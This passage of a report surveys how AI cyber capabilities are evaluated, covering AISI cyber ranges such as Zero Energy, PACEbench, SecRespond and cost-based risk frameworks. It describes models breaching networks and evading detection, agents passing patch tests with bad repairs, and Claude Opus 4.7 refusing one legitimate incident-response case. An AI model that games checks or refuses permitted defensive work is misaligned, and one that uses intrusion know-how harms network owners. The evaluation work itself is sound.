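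The prediction may also rest on a wrong idea of what is difficult for a model. A large, unfamiliar program takes a person a long time to read, but a model can get through it quickly. Heavily examined software should have fewer flaws left, but it may also have a long public record of past flaws that a model can learn from. Neither explanation has been tested on FrontierCyber. However, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* notes that Cybench's difficulty labels, which are based on human times, do not always match how models perform.

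The order of the bands matters because Irregular defines a model's capability as the highest level of difficulty it can reach. By that definition, Astra's 39% on Hard is its most important result, but its meaning depends on how accurate the Hard label is. Irregular compares its predictions with what models solve and can use the comparison to correct them, which should improve the labels for later models. But reordering the challenges according to Astra's results and then using the new order to judge Astra would be circular.

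This problem does not affect the comparison between the two models, because both faced the same 226 challenges. Astra solved two and a half times as many as Sol, regardless of how the challenges were labelled. Irregular also estimates that Astra's successful solutions across all its tests cost about a third as much as Sol's, assuming the same price per token.

The score of zero on the Elite band is weak evidence of a limit on ability because, according to OpenAI, the band has only seven challenges. A model with a 30% chance of solving each one would fail all seven about one time in twelve. Some of the challenges may also be unsolvable.

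### Hardened targets

Irregular reports that Astra found zero-days in a widely used database system, a browser and a phone, but never broke into a fully hardened target. In the browser test, for instance, Irregular had switched off the sandbox that normally contains such attacks. OpenAI's own experts, however, report successful attacks on the official release of a browser and on a hardened operating system.

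Both accounts can be true. OpenAI gave Astra up to 64 helpers, web access and well over a day for the browser. Irregular tested it without public internet access, and may have used a smaller budget or a stricter definition of "fully hardened". OpenAI's result is better evidence of what Astra can do with generous resources, while Irregular's is better for comparing Astra with Sol.

Neither is fully independent. Irregular is a separate company, but it worked with OpenAI on the evaluation. Both withhold details of the new flaws to give the software's makers time to fix them. This is sensible, but it means outsiders cannot yet check the individual findings.

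FrontierCyber still doesn't include defenders watching for an attack. Irregular says it could add challenges in which the model has to avoid setting off alarms, and its results suggest that this would change how models compare. On Irregular's separate short tasks about evading detection, Astra succeeded 52% of the time and Sol 51%, although Astra was far better at finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that tests of a single skill also don't measure whether a model can put steps in the right order and adapt when one fails, which an attack across several machines requires.

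## Can a test show whether a model can carry out a whole attack?

Breaking into one machine rarely gives an attacker what they want. A company's customer records, for example, are usually on a different machine from its public website and protected by further passwords. A cyber range simulates a network of several machines instead of a single target, so it can test whether a model can get from one machine to another.

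Suppose a small company has a web server, some office computers and a database. An agent that controls the web server discovers that the database accepts connections only from the office computers. It also finds an old backup and an unlabelled password, and has to decide which to follow up first. If the password opens an office computer, the agent has to remember it because it may open other machines too. Otherwise, it has to go back to the backup before it uses up its budget trying the password. MOTP, the puzzle with the flawed login page, requires little of this because the attack ends once the agent gets past the login.

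AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* gives a similar reason for using ranges. Even expert-level puzzles test specific skills in isolation, while a real attack links dozens of steps across several machines and can take experts days or weeks. AISI had begun by adapting public CTFs, but in the talk *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, Ghanem (2025) explained that these puzzles were too simple, too unlike real systems, and poor at representing defenders' monitoring. He described ranges with several operating systems, realistic network layouts and defensive tools. However, the first two ranges on which AISI reported Mythos Preview's results had no defensive tools and no active defenders.

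### The Last Ones

The first range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a company's network. The agent already has access to the network and must copy sensitive data from a protected internal database. AISI divides the attack into 32 steps and estimates that it would take a person 20 hours.

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), which reuses AISI's data, describes the set-up. The 32 steps form nine milestones, so evaluators can see how far an unfinished attempt got. The agent works in a simple loop on a machine with Kali Linux and extra security tools, and it can use up to 100 million tokens. The harness condenses the record of earlier work so that such a long attempt can continue. This adds a difficulty that short puzzles lack, because a lost detail, such as where a password came from, may matter many steps later.

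In April 2026, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The three finished attempts account for 96 of the roughly 220 steps it completed across all ten attempts, so the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6's average.

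A month later, AISI reported that a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview had finished in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to measure these rates precisely, but AISI took the change as a sign that a model's abilities can grow notably without a new release.

A small gain in reliability at each step can greatly increase an agent's chance of finishing a long task. Suppose that all 32 steps are equally difficult and that a single failure ends the attack. An agent that succeeds at 96.3% of steps would have a 30% chance of finishing, and one that succeeds at 98.4% would have a 60% chance. Real attempts require less reliability because an agent can retry a failed step or take another route, but the example helps explain how a range can go from unsolved to often solved within a few weeks.

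Mythos Preview was still benefiting from extra tokens when it reached the limit of 100 million. Two older models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and GPT-4o, were limited to 10 million, so their results may understate how far they could have got.

Finishing The Last Ones shows that a model can plan and carry out a long attack on a small, vulnerable network once it is inside. AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended one. The test did not penalize the agent for setting off alarms, so it had no incentive to avoid them.

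### Cooling Tower

AISI's second range simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the computers that run the machinery in a plant. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) describes it as a seven-step attack. The early version of Mythos Preview never finished it. The newer version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts, making it the first model to complete both ranges.

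Mythos Preview got stuck in the parts of the range that consist of ordinary office technology, so AISI warned that this early failure did not necessarily show weakness at attacking industrial systems. Any range with a fixed order of steps has this problem, because an agent that gets stuck early never attempts the later steps. Evaluators can reduce the problem by starting some attempts further along, with the earlier steps already done.

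Cooling Tower also shows that the number of steps is a poor guide to difficulty. It has less than a quarter as many steps as The Last Ones, yet it took longer for a model to solve. One designer might divide a task into five steps that another would count as one.

### Single tasks and whole operations

Irregular's tests of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol suggest that models can do well on short tasks but much worse on whole operations, which is a reason to test them on ranges. On short tasks that simulate network attacks, Irregular reports average success rates of 100% for Astra and 94% for Sol. On CyScenarioBench, where a model has to carry out an operation from start to finish and recover from failures along the way, Astra succeeded 59% of the time and Sol 27%.

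The two models perform almost equally on the short network tasks, but Astra does clearly better on the longer scenarios. This doesn't prove that Astra is better at planning, because the scenarios may also require skills such as finding vulnerabilities, where Astra has a larger lead, and small differences in reliability add up over many steps. Whatever the reason, results on the short tasks would have poorly predicted results on the longer scenarios.

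Astra completed nine of the ten scenarios at least once, including one that no OpenAI model had completed before. GPT-5.3-Codex, released earlier in 2026, had completed none.

AISI found a smaller difference of the same kind when it tested an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download. AISI reports that the model performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, but only about as well as Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on the ranges. A comparison based on short tasks would have made it look three months more advanced.

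### Healthy machines and firewalls

Ranges can also be too easy because everything in them is there to be attacked. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *PACEbench*, call this a "presumption of guilt": the agent knows that the machine in front of it has a vulnerability. An intruder in a real network may spend hours on a machine that has none they can use. The researchers therefore built challenges of four kinds, all based on publicly known vulnerabilities:

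- Seventeen challenges have one vulnerable machine. Between 30% and 86% of the human practitioners who had tried them succeeded.
- Seven have several machines, and the agent doesn't know how many are vulnerable. Some networks include fully updated machines with common applications as distractions.
- Five require the agent to take over one machine in order to reach the next.
- Three put a web application firewall in front of a vulnerable website. This is a program that blocks requests that look like attacks.

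The firewalls were the latest versions of three widely used products and had no publicly known vulnerabilities. To pass, an agent had to find a new way around the firewall or a zero-day in it. As in a CTF, the agent proved success by submitting a hidden flag. Liu and colleagues gave each model five attempts and counted a challenge as solved if any attempt succeeded.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 7 of the 17 single-machine challenges, the most of the seven models tested. It scored about 26% on the networks with several machines and 27% on the chained attacks. Some models could exploit a flaw in isolation but failed when the same flaw was in a larger network. In one chained challenge, agents took over the first server but got no further. No model passed any of the three firewall challenges.

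Liu and colleagues concluded that current models did not yet pose a general threat in cyberattacks. That was a broad conclusion to draw from the models they tested, which included GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash but not the larger versions of either. Some of the open-weight models also stopped because the record of their work had grown too long for them to process. Results depended on the harness too, as Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 65% higher overall with the researchers' own harness than with a rival one.

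The overall ranking is uncertain too. PACEbench combines a model's results on the four kinds of challenge into a weighted score, which the paper gives as 0.241 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 0.185 for GPT-5-mini. But applying the paper's weights to GPT-5-mini's published results gives 0.244, which would put it slightly ahead. One of the paper's figures must be wrong. This error does not affect the paper's most important finding, the zeros against the firewalls.

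### Zero Energy

AISI meant its third range with published results, Zero Energy, to be much harder. It simulates a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI spent five months on it with help from SpecterOps, an American security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government body that advises on computer security, helped review the design.

According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, the network has three separate sections for the company's general business, management and research. Each has its own system of Windows accounts and permissions. Administrators use a dedicated computer for sensitive work, the network signs or encrypts its internal traffic, and automatic protection runs on individual machines.

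The agent starts on a Kali Linux machine that is connected to the network, but it has no username or password for the network. It has to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section. To prove this, it must submit a value derived from the administrator's password, which serves the same purpose as the flag in a CTF. AISI told the models the objective and gave them no hints.

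The biggest change from The Last Ones to Zero Energy is that nobody planted a route to the goal. In *Cyber Ranges for AI*, SpecterOps advertises "known completion paths" for the ranges it sells, but Zero Energy had none. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports, relying on another publication's summary, that the NCSC's review had found no complete route. As with a search for zero-days, failure by every model would not have shown that the network was secure.

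AISI published its results on 1 December 2026. Two of the three models succeeded every time they had the chance:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra ended early because of an unrelated technical fault. Both Astra models found a route through the network, so Sol's failures show a limit of that model under these conditions, and not merely that the network was secure.

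These times measure how long the models ran, so they are not comparable with the 20 hours for The Last Ones, which is an estimate of human working time. The median run of GPT-6.2 Astra used 73.1 million tokens, at about $2.30 per million. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, which would be about 22 million tokens at the same price. A test with a limit of 10 million tokens would therefore probably have recorded no successes and made the network look safe from this model.

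AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The models also formed hypotheses about the network, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, an approach AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. AISI took this as a sign that the models were better able to solve unfamiliar problems.

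Liu and colleagues found with PACEbench that no tested model could get past a defence. That broad conclusion is now out of date, because a year later two models repeatedly got through Zero Energy, a network with several defences. Their finding about networks was already out of date in April, when Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones. However, Zero Energy uses different protections from PACEbench, so its results don't show that Astra would get past PACEbench's three firewalls.

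### What made Zero Energy easier or harder

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal machines without first taking over the outward-facing ones, so they skipped what AISI had intended as the first part of the attack. They still had no passwords. The result therefore overstates how well the models would do from outside the network. If Sol had the same advantage, the error is unlikely to explain why Astra succeeded and Sol failed.

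Starting from inside is realistic for some attacks, since an intruder may have bought access or be following an earlier intruder. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes one model saving time and money by building on a different model's progress against a target. Real networks also contain configuration errors that their owners have missed, as AISI missed this one. AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately in the next version, which should show how much the error helped.

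The automatic protection could block some actions, but no person or AI system responded to the attack, for example by investigating a warning, disconnecting a machine or changing a password. The result therefore also overstates what the models could do against a company with an alert security team. The size of this effect is unknown, because Zero Energy did not test whether the models could avoid detection.

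AISI had also switched off some of Windows' built-in protections because they did not work well inside the simulation. One of them, Credential Guard, keeps stored login details separate from the rest of the system. The machines lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards, although AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Both conditions probably made the attack easier than it would be against a company that uses every protection and installs updates promptly, but not much easier than against a company that does neither.

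The network was small and ran entirely on the company's own machines, whereas most organisations rely on cloud services for at least some of their accounts and security. The small size could have made the attack easier, because the agent had less to explore and fewer chances to get lost. But Zero Energy also had no real users who might make mistakes and none of the forgotten, outdated systems that build up in an old company, which could have made the attack harder by leaving fewer easy ways in. The result doesn't show how well the models could attack cloud services, because they never had to attack any.

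The goal was also narrow, since the agent only had to recover the administrator's password value. In the seven-stage attack chain, an intruder would still have to use that access, for example to find the research and copy it out without being stopped. Readers who take "solved" on Zero Energy to mean that the company lost its data will therefore overestimate the agent's ability to complete an attack. The Last Ones covers more of the chain in this respect because it ends with the data, though its network is much weaker.

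OpenAI's safeguards were off during the tests, which is appropriate for measuring capability but means the result overstates what an ordinary user could achieve with the public version. OpenAI reports that when it tested attempts to get around the cyber safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and Sol refused 59%. These rates don't give the chance of completing Zero Energy, because an attack takes a long series of actions and OpenAI may cut off the account before it is finished.

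Other conditions held the models back. AISI gave them no internet access, and a better harness, a larger budget or directions from a human expert might have improved the results. AISI therefore calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). That is reasonable for attacks inside a network like Zero Energy, but not for attacks on defended companies. The router error and the lack of responders may have helped the models more than these limits hindered them.

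### Defenders who respond

Both RAND and AISI want tests with active defenders. In April, AISI said it would build ranges with monitoring and a real-time response to attacks, because ranges without defences would soon be so easy that they could not be used to tell the best models apart. Zero Energy has some monitoring but no real-time response, and the NCSC cautioned that Zero Energy provides no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

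The running times indicate roughly how quickly defenders would have to respond. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took a little over five hours. A team that noticed the intrusion and permanently shut the agent out within five hours would have stopped all 12 runs, and a team that needed 15 hours would have stopped at least half. The same team would have had far more time against GPT-6 Astra, whose median run took 42.6 hours. The newer model's speed is therefore a security concern in itself, even though both models succeeded in every run.

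This estimate assumes that the models would have worked the same way if someone had been watching. An agent that had to avoid raising alarms might move more slowly, and one that expected to lose access might hurry or prepare another way in.

Adding defenders would make the results harder to compare. Human teams differ in skill, get tired and learn from one attempt to the next. Automatic defenders would behave more consistently, but they might miss things a person would notice. A failed attack could mean a weak attacker or a strong defence, so evaluators would have to run several models against the same defence and know how good that defence was.

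## How well is defensive work tested?

A security team that stopped an attack like the one on Zero Energy would have worked for months beforehand to make the network harder to attack, and it would have more work afterwards. The amount of testing varies greatly between its main jobs:

- **Finding flaws in the organisation's own code.** Many benchmarks cover this, often by showing a model one function at a time.
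- **Repairing those flaws.** This is probably the best-tested defensive job. The references of *CWE-bench* (2026) alone include PatchEval, Vul4Py, PatchBench, AutoPatchBench and ZeroDayBench.
- **Sorting alerts**, which means deciding which warnings from monitoring software deserve attention. A few benchmarks cover this, most of them from 2026.
- **Investigating an intrusion.** A few benchmarks have models search the records of a staged attack.
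- **Containing the damage**, for example by cutting off the attacker's access. In the main defensive benchmarks, a model at most writes a plan for this.
- **Restoring systems** so that people can safely use them again. Here too, the tests stop at a written plan.

*DefenderBench* (Zhang, Côté and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to cover several of these jobs in one package. Models pick out malicious messages and web pages, answer multiple-choice questions, spot vulnerable functions and repair vulnerable code. In two further tasks, which are offensive rather than defensive, they take over a simulated network.

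The benchmark is named after defenders, but two of the eight results in its overall score, which is an unweighted average, come from attack tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first with 81.7 out of 100, and Llama 3.3 70B, the best open-weight model, scored 71.8. Most of Claude's lead came from the attack tasks, on which it had perfect marks. Without them, the averages are 75.5 and 73.5.

### Rare flaws and false alarms

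Two of DefenderBench's tasks each give the model 500 C functions to classify as vulnerable or not. Guessing would score about 50, and the best models scored only 58.2 on one task and 59.6 on the other. The models saw each function without the rest of its program, which makes some flaws very hard to recognise.

Newer models did better when Dahiya and colleagues tested them on 150 functions. However, about half of those functions were vulnerable, a far larger share than in real software.

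Suppose a company's software has 10,000 functions, of which 10 are vulnerable. A detector catches 95% of the vulnerable functions and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. On average, it finds 9.5 of the 10 flaws and raises 499.5 false alarms, so fewer than 2% of its 509 alerts are right. On a benchmark with 5,000 vulnerable and 5,000 safe functions, the same detector would produce 4,750 correct alerts and 250 false alarms, so 95% of its alerts would be right.

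The share of alerts that are right is called precision. It depends on the base rate p (the share of functions that are vulnerable), the share r of vulnerable functions that the detector catches and the share f of safe functions that it wrongly flags:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

When flaws are rare, the false-alarm rate f affects precision much more than the detection rate r does. Even if the detector caught all 10 flaws, its precision would be under 2%. For half of its alerts to be right, f would have to fall from 5% to about 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low takes thousands of safe functions, but the test by Dahiya and colleagues has 72.

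The specialised model in the study raised the fewest false alarms, and 90% of its alerts were right. At the same detection and false-alarm rates, it would find about 8 of the 10 flaws in the company's software and raise about 970 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of its alerts would be right. If each false alarm took ten minutes to check, one person would need four weeks to check them all. The real number of false alarms could be lower, because much ordinary code may be easier to recognise as safe than the functions in the test.

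False alarms are less of a problem when an agent has to prove each finding, for example with an input that crashes the program, because software can then discard any finding without proof. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on language models and vulnerabilities, reports that agents have found and confirmed flaws in real software without human intervention. Automatic confirmation works best for flaws whose effects software can detect.

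People in the same company may also disagree about which detector is best. *SecLens*, by Halder, Saxena and colleagues, tested 12 models on 406 tasks from 93 open-source projects and weighted the results for different jobs. Qwen3-Coder earned an A (76.3 out of 100) for a head of engineering, who wants few false alarms and quick, cheap results, but a D (45.2) for a head of security, who cares most about not missing serious flaws. The researchers set the weights partly by judgement, so the exact grades mean little, but a single ranking would hide this trade-off.

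### When does a repair count?

DefenderBench's repair task has 240 pieces of vulnerable code. It grades each answer by its similarity to the human-repaired version, as measured by CodeBLEU. For comparison, Zhang and colleagues included a program that returned the vulnerable code unchanged. This program scored 83.2, higher than any model, because most security repairs change only a few lines. The researchers acknowledge that CodeBLEU may be unsuitable for such small edits.

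Newer benchmarks run the repaired program instead. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes the usual check. A repair counts if the program no longer crashes on an input that used to crash it and still passes the project's ordinary tests.

A bad repair can pass both parts. Suppose a photo program crashes when an image file states the wrong size for its contents. A good repair compares the stated size with the actual data. But an agent could also pass by making the program reject that one file, by switching off the whole image format if no test uses it, or by copying the official repair from the project's version history. All of these get the same mark as a good repair. Developers also use successful attempts to train models, so models may learn to write more bad repairs from the ones that pass.

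Some benchmarks check repairs more strictly. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) has 116 repair tasks from software that uses a language model. The repaired software must build correctly, keep its existing functions working and block several variants of the attack. The benchmark uses several variants because one example of an attack rarely covers every way to exploit a flaw.

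*PatchBench* (2026) has 213 tasks from 32 projects and uses fuzzing to produce more inputs that crash the vulnerable program. It also moves old flaws into newer versions of the software and alters the code around them, which makes memorised repairs less useful.

Automatic repair has improved quickly. According to Halder and colleagues, the best agents on SEC-bench, a 2025 benchmark, repaired at most 34% of the flaws. *SoK* reports that by November 2026 agents had repaired real software without human intervention. It rates their work "expert" for models in what it calls the partner tier and "capable", a lower grade, for public models. These ratings describe what agents have demonstrated, so they don't measure how likely any particular repair is to be sound.

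### Sorting alerts

In many organisations, a security operations centre watches for signs of an attack. Its monitoring software raises large numbers of alerts, and *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) notes that the vast majority don't point to a threat that needs action. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) points out that overloaded analysts can often investigate only some of the alerts. A false alarm can therefore take up time that analysts needed to investigate a real attack.

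*Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026) tested models on two sets of alerts with different base rates. GPT-5 correctly judged 98% of the first set, which had 50 real attacks and 50 false alarms, and 97.1% of the second, which had 5 real attacks and 30 false alarms. The scores are nearly the same, but GPT-5 missed one of the five real attacks in the second set.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 also found four of those five attacks and judged 88.6% of the second set correctly. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 85.7% while missing every attack. Accuracy alone is therefore a poor measure when attacks are rare, and evaluators need to report missed attacks and false alarms separately.

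GPT-5 dismissed all 80 false alarms in the two sets, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of nearly 4%. At that rate, a centre that receives 10,000 false alarms a day would have to investigate almost 400 of them.

In real work, analysts also have to look for evidence before they judge an alert. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* introduces Alert-Bench, in which an agent starts with one alert and searches a working log system before deciding whether to pass the alert on.

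### Investigating an intrusion

A model's investigations are hard to test on a real company's records because nobody has a complete list of the intrusions in them. If the model missed an attack that the staff had also missed, its score would not drop. Researchers therefore use staged attacks, published reports or malicious programs they have run themselves, for which they know the answers.

*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025) uses multiple-choice questions so that a program can grade the answers. The researchers, from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, ran malicious programs in a sealed environment and recorded what the programs did. The 609 questions on these records have up to ten options, and an answer is correct only if the model selects every correct option and no wrong one. Models answered 23 to 34% correctly, compared with 0.63% for guessing. Another 588 questions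 cover 45 published reports on attackers and their methods, and models answered 43 to 53% of these correctly.

The exact-match rule is strict, since an analyst who identified three of four suspicious actions would still be useful. But the test also makes the work easier by providing selected evidence and specific questions about it. The researchers left alert sorting and incident response for later because analysts' priorities depend on their organisation, so there is often no single correct order. They had not yet tested Claude 4 or GPT-5, so the scores do not cover current models.

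In *ExCyTIn-Bench*, by Wu, Velazco and colleagues (2025), the model has to find the evidence itself. The researchers staged eight attacks, all modelled on real ones, against a fictional company. The model works as an agent and writes database queries to search 57 tables of records, such as sign-ins and emails, without being told how the tables are organised.

The researchers linked each alert to the accounts, machines and addresses it mentioned. A language model then wrote questions in which the agent starts from one alert and has to follow these links to find a detail connected with another. In one case, the agent had to find an account's security identifier. The reference solution looks up the user and then the identifier, but GPT-4o got the right answer by a longer route through the email records.

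A correct answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if it contains something from an earlier step of the solution, with 0.4 points for the step just before the end, 0.16 for the one before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best average on the 589 test questions, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. Because of partial credit, 0.606 does not mean Claude answered 61% of the questions correctly. SentinelLABS quotes an earlier version of the paper, in which the best score was 0.368, so part of its case against the models is out of date.

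ExCyTIn-Bench partly measures skill with databases. Models with a higher share of successful queries also tended to score higher, with a correlation of 0.86. When Wu and colleagues removed the alerts to imitate an attack that the monitoring software had missed, GPT-4o's average score fell from 0.260 to 0.213, and when they kept only the alerts, it rose to 0.459. The rise is unsurprising because the questions came from the alerts, but a real investigator may have no alert to start from.

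### Planning the clean-up

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) set a longer task in *SecRespond*. They attacked ten cloud computers in different ways and saved a copy of each computer's disk afterwards. The agent receives this copy, the alerts and the results of security scans. It has to report how the attacker got in, what they left behind and which weaknesses remain, then write a plan to remove what was left and repair the weaknesses.

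Only 30 to 40% of the attackers' actions set off an alert. The rest left traces such as altered files, which the agent finds only if it searches beyond the alerts. Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each describing one finding and the evidence for it. For each checkpoint, the agent can earn up to three points for detection (noticing the problem, supporting it with evidence and identifying its cause) and up to two for planning (proposing a correct fix and making it complete).

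The table shows some of the 23 models.

| Model | Detection | Planning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (nine cases) | 79.0% | 65.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.2% | 58.0% |
| Qwen3.7 Max | 78.0% | 54.3% |
| GLM-5.1 | 76.3% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 70.7% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.8% | 31.5% |

Every model did better at detection than at planning. A typical plan removed a malicious program but did not replace the stolen passwords or check that the company's services still worked. Models were also much better at finding malicious files and processes than at finding the hidden changes that let an attacker return. Most models still found about half of these changes or more, while a conventional scanner found 2.1%.

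Claude Opus 4.7 refused one case on safety grounds, and its averages exclude that case. Counting the refusal as zero would lower its detection score to 71.1% and move it from first place to eighth. Excluding the case is reasonable when measuring ability, but a company choosing a model for an emergency would want to count it.

The models planned poorly partly because they had no routine to follow. When Wang and colleagues gave them a general procedure from a working response team, GPT-5.4's planning score on one case rose from 26% to 83%. But on another case, GLM-5.1's detection score fell by 12 points with the procedure, perhaps because the model stopped searching once it had completed its steps.

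SecRespond's agents know that somebody has broken into the computer, so the test does not measure how often they would wrongly report an attack on a healthy one. The attacker is also no longer active, and nobody carries out the agents' plans. A plan that looks complete could still lock out staff or give a real attacker time to react. SentinelLABS criticises earlier benchmarks for leaving out measures that security teams care about, such as the time it takes to detect and contain an attack, and SecRespond leaves them out too.

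### Language models as judges

A program can check a flag or a multiple-choice answer, but it can't easily grade a report, so SecRespond uses language models as judges. SentinelLABS distrusts this practice, mainly because the judge often comes from the same company as the model under test. The grading instructions are also often public, so a developer could train a model to get higher scores from the judge without making it better at the work.

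SentinelLABS overstates how common the practice is when it claims in its summary that all current benchmarks use language models to evaluate other models. In its own discussion of CyberSOCEval, it describes models writing the questions and a program grading the answers. Using models to write questions can still cause bias. Meta's Llama models wrote these questions, and Deason and colleagues acknowledge that this could favour other Llama models, although security experts checked every question.

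A judge's effect on the results depends on what it has to decide. In ExCyTIn-Bench, GPT-4o mostly checks whether an answer matches a known detail, such as an account's identifier, which leaves little room for preference. Deciding whether a repair is sound is harder. On one benchmark of real repairs that *SoK* cites, a language model agreed with a careful human reader in 85% of cases. An error rate near 15% could easily hide a small difference between two models.

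SecRespond's checkpoints limit the judges' freedom because the experts decided in advance what a good report should contain. Three models from different companies (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) mark each checkpoint, and the score is their average. Any two judges gave the same mark on 72 to 75% of the checkpoints, and the GPT judge was the strictest. All three judges were also among the models under test, but none clearly favoured models from its own family, which largely resolves the concern about favouritism.

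The researchers also had a security expert mark ten attempts at each of 60 checkpoints without seeing the judges' marks. The expert and the judges differed by an average of 0.15 points. They were within one point of each other on 98% of the checkpoints, but planning marks can only be 0, 1 or 2, so a judge that always gave 1 would never be more than one point off. With only one expert, the comparison also can't show how much specialists would disagree among themselves.

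The benchmark is public, so developers could train for the test, and the checkpoints do less to address this worry. A report also gets no credit for finding a real problem that the experts left off the list. The scoring formula does not subtract points for false findings, so a long report full of suspicions could score well and still leave a security team with false alarms to check.

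## What would turn a test score into an estimate of risk?

A test of attack skills leaves out several things that determine how much harm a model is likely to cause:

- who would use the model, and what they can already do without it
- which stage of an attack holds those people back now
- how much cheaper or easier the model makes that stage
- how much of this gain safeguards and defenders take away
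- whether the model stays within its instructions, since an agent that oversteps them can do harm without any attacker.

There is no agreed scale for the result either. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a consultation of experts in the United States, refers to a "current lack of reliable metrics for cybersecurity".

### What an attack costs

Google DeepMind's 2025 framework deals mainly with the stages of an attack and the time, money and skill they require. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger of AI in this field is that it could let attackers complete demanding stages with few resources. They borrow their method from economists, who measure inflation by tracking the price of a basket of typical goods. The framework instead tracks the resources needed to carry out a set of typical attacks.

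The first step is to fill the basket. The researchers used more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, a public database of major incidents and reports on real break-ins from Mandiant, Google's security company. They looked for attacks that were common, did serious damage and stood to gain from AI, and settled on seven types:

- phishing
- malware, such as ransomware
- denial of service, which overwhelms a system with traffic
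- man-in-the-middle attacks, which intercept messages between two parties
- SQL injection
- zero-day attacks
- cross-site scripting, which plants malicious code in a web page that other people visit.

The second step is to find the bottlenecks. Ten of Google's security experts estimated what it would cost to repeat 13 well-known attacks, including WannaCry and SolarWinds. For each stage of an attack, they gave the working days and expenses an average expert at Google would need without AI. The researchers valued the working time at a salary of $500,000 and called a stage a bottleneck if it accounted for at least 10% of the attack's total cost.

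| Stage | Average share of the cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

These shares are rough. Only one expert made the initial estimates for six of the 13 attacks, and leaving out SolarWinds lowers the share for actions on objectives to 11%. A criminal who earns and knows less than a Google expert may also get stuck at different stages.

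In the third step of the framework, evaluators test a model on the bottlenecks to find out how much time it saves, how reliably it works, how much skill its user still needs and how easily it can repeat the task on other targets. In practice, the study measured success rates on 50 unpublished hacking challenges from the company Pattern Labs. Allowed 30 commands per challenge, an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of the 50, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded at 40% of the tasks on staying hidden, 30% of those on writing malware, 11% of those on gathering information and 6% of those on exploitation. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that the model could not give attackers breakthrough capabilities. Their conclusion was about early 2025 and does not apply to a model like GPT-6 Astra.

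The last step, which would turn capability into something closer to risk, is still largely a plan. It would combine the results into a "cost differential score" showing how much cheaper the model makes attacks. The study has a colour-coded chart of possible savings by stage, but no numerical score. The success rates cannot serve as that score, because a model that solves 40% of the puzzles about staying hidden does not cut the cost of staying hidden by 40%.

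A worked example shows why the plan is still useful. Suppose an attack costs 100 units, with 10 spent on one stage and 60 on another. A model that cuts the cost of the 10-unit stage by 90% saves 9 units. A model that cuts the cost of the 60-unit stage by only 50% saves 30. If c is the cost of a stage and s is the share of it that the model saves, then:

total saving = c₁s₁ + c₂s₂ + … + cₙsₙ

An attacker with 80 units to spend could carry out this attack with the second model, which reduces the total cost to 70, but not with the first, which reduces it only to 91. A benchmark for the smaller stage would still make the first model look more dangerous.

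By the survey's averages, a model that did all the exploitation for free would save about 10% of the cost of an attack, and one that halved the cost of weaponization would save 18%. The many tests of exploitation may still be relevant to the larger cost, because attackers often build their exploits in advance, which counts as weaponization. ExploitBench may therefore cover part of the most expensive stage. Reconnaissance is a clearer gap, since it accounts for about a fifth of the cost and has few tests.

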